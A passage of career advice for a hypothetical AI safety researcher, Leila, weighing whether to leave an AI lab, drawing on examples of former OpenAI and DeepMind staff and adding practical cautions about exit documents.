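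Former staff have done very different things after leaving. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn about AI. Joe Benton moved to METR to build outside checks on the companies, and Geoffrey Irving left AISI to start a nonprofit. Jan Leike left OpenAI and continued his safety research at Anthropic. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and started Anthropic. Whether Anthropic makes the world safer is unsettled, but it added another competitor to the race, so leaving a company over safety doesn't guarantee that the next job will reduce risk.

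These are also the leavers whose names people know. A researcher who resigned, searched for a year and took an ordinary software job would not appear on any such list. Leila should therefore compare her current job with one she could realistically get, and start applying while she still has a salary unless her current work is doing serious harm. When she leaves, she should take no company documents and show the exit papers to a lawyer before signing anything.
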